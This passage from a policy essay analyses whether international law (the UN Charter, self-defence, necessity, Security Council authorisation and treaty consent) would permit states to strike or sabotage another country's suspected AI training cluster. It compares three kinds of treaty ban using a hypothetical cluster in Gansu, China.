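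Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think this allows a state to strike first when an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces burned an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that will finish in three months, and may produce a model that someone may later misuse, falls far short of that test.

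MIRI's draft claims that Article 51 supports pre-emptive action because threats from superintelligence could develop so quickly. A newer reading of imminence helps this argument a little. Some governments and lawyers consider an attack imminent if the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it, even if the attack would come later. Supporters of the draft could argue that the last chance comes before the model exists. But this reading still requires that somebody be preparing an attack, and a laboratory that might lose control of its AI by accident is not preparing one.

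The law has another defence for accidents, called necessity. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. The ship was registered in Liberia, but no government protested. A runaway AI project could likewise threaten harm that nobody intended. However, the data centre would be on another state's territory, so attacking it could be aggression, which necessity cannot excuse. Necessity might at most excuse a cyberattack that fell short of force, such as briefly cutting off the network, if the danger was imminent enough.

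Such a cyberattack could also be justified as a countermeasure, but only against a state that had accepted the limits and broken them. States would therefore have the fewest legal options against the outsiders that MIRI's draft is partly meant to stop.

Past reactions to preventive strikes do not establish a clear rule. Israel called its 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously. When Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, few governments objected. Iran's representative told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026 were wars of aggression, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). If one government bombed another's AI cluster, both could cite precedents to support their positions.

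The UN Security Council can authorise force against any threat to the peace, even one that is not imminent. In 2004 a panel of senior officials appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended that states bring evidence of such threats to the Council instead of acting alone. This is the soundest legal route, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a decision. The Council could therefore authorise an attack on a cluster in most countries, but not in the United States or China, which carry out most of the largest training runs.

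A state may consent to others using force on its territory, and the members of an AI agreement might give that consent in advance. The 1960 treaty that guaranteed the independence of Cyprus shows the danger. It reserved a right for Britain, Greece and Turkey to "take action" alone to restore the island's constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974. The guarantors disagreed about whether "action" included force, and Turkish troops are still there. MIRI's draft sets tighter limits, since it lists the permitted means and prohibits permanent occupation. But a government could withdraw its consent when an attack was coming, and lawyers would then dispute whether the earlier consent still counted. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

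### One suspected cluster under three kinds of ban

The drafters could resolve the conflict by protecting every cluster, by protecting only those that accept inspection, or by letting a joint body suspend protection for a particular site.

Suppose that the United States and China have accepted the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations along with one of these bans. American satellites photograph a new building in the Chinese province of Gansu with far more cooling than its neighbours. The building is not on any list and seems to draw about 14 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. An engineer who has left China tells American officials that the building is being used to train a forbidden model. The Chinese government replies that the computers inside are used to forecast the weather.

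| Type of ban | Evidence needed before an attack | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | None would be enough | Nobody may authorise an attack | A forbidden run may continue |
| Inspected sites only | The building is unlisted and really contains an AI cluster | The attacking government | That government may be wrong |
| Suspendable | Proof of a breach, or a refusal of access that supports other evidence | A joint body | A veto blocks it, and without a veto rivals may not join |

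Under an **unconditional ban**, Washington may not attack the building, however good its evidence. It can ask for an inspection, cut off chip supplies, impose sanctions and try to persuade other countries to join in. It needs enough evidence to convince those countries, but a mistake would cause financial losses rather than deaths.

The obvious objection is that the training would continue. Under MIRI's timetable, Beijing would have five days to explain itself, then another day to open the site once the council had ordered an inspection. The cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations every three days, so it would pass the ceiling before inspectors arrived. But it would pass the ceiling under all three bans, since Washington could hardly detect the run, confirm it and attack within three days either. The delay matters less for very large runs. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, like the one estimated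 earlier from a power meter, would take these 10,000 chips almost two and a half years, long enough for sanctions to have some effect. If a breakthrough in algorithms made a small run dangerous, sanctions would not have that much time to work.

If a ban protected only inspected sites, a neutral body could establish within minutes that a building was not on the list of those sites. It could not tell from outside whether the building contained AI chips or was, for example, a weather centre, which would also be missing from the list. Washington would have to judge that for itself, and would bear the blame if it destroyed a weather centre. Even if the ban did not protect the building, the UN Charter would still prohibit a missile strike on it. In practice, the ban would mainly leave room for covert cyber sabotage, the kind that victims find hardest to trace.

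This ban would reward openness. An owner who declared a cluster and let inspectors in would get firm protection, while one who hid it would risk attack. But inspectors would have to confirm that the cluster was not training a forbidden model, which requires access to the computation itself. Under a plain sabotage ban, they would not need to know what it was training. Both governments would probably not declare their military clusters, so the ban would give the least protection to the clusters they valued most.

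The drafters could reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by requiring a warning first. Washington would notify the neutral body of its suspicion, and Beijing would have 14 days to list the building and admit inspectors. If the building were really a weather centre, its owner could prevent the attack by letting inspectors confirm this. The delay would also give a guilty owner time to move the weights elsewhere, though 10,000 chips would be harder to move.

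**A ban that a joint body can suspend.** Under this ban, the building starts with full protection, and Washington has to convince the joint body to suspend it. The body would question the engineer, buy its own satellite images and ask Beijing for access. If it found a breach, it could suspend protection for only that building for 30 days and permit only certain measures, such as shutting off the power. Protection would return as soon as Beijing let inspectors in. MIRI's draft lets its council recommend Protective Actions once the council has found a violation. Making that recommendation compulsory and removing each member's right to act alone would turn the draft into this kind of ban.

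The outcome would then depend on the voting rule. If the United States and China both had to agree, China would vote no, and the ban would in practice be unconditional. If a majority of 15 states were enough, other countries could in effect approve an American attack on Chinese territory. China would be very unlikely to sign such a treaty, and the United States would not accept the same risk to a building in Nevada. One compromise would let a majority order inspections and sanctions but require consensus for anything that damaged the site.

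An unconditional ban with fast inspections and heavy sanctions therefore seems the best of the three for the two rivals. They would give up an option that would be extremely dangerous to use against a nuclear power, and a neutral body would have to judge only whether someone attacked a site, not whether the attack was justified. People who think the next forbidden training run could kill everyone will reasonably reject such a ban, since no sanction would matter afterwards.

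A joint body could work much better if the building were in a smaller country that had joined neither agreement, because the United States and China could both vote to act without approving an attack on themselves. If Russia, Britain and France did not object, the Security Council could also make the action lawful. The smaller country would have had no say in the limits, but the United States and China, which seldom trust each other's intelligence, would both have had to accept the evidence against it.
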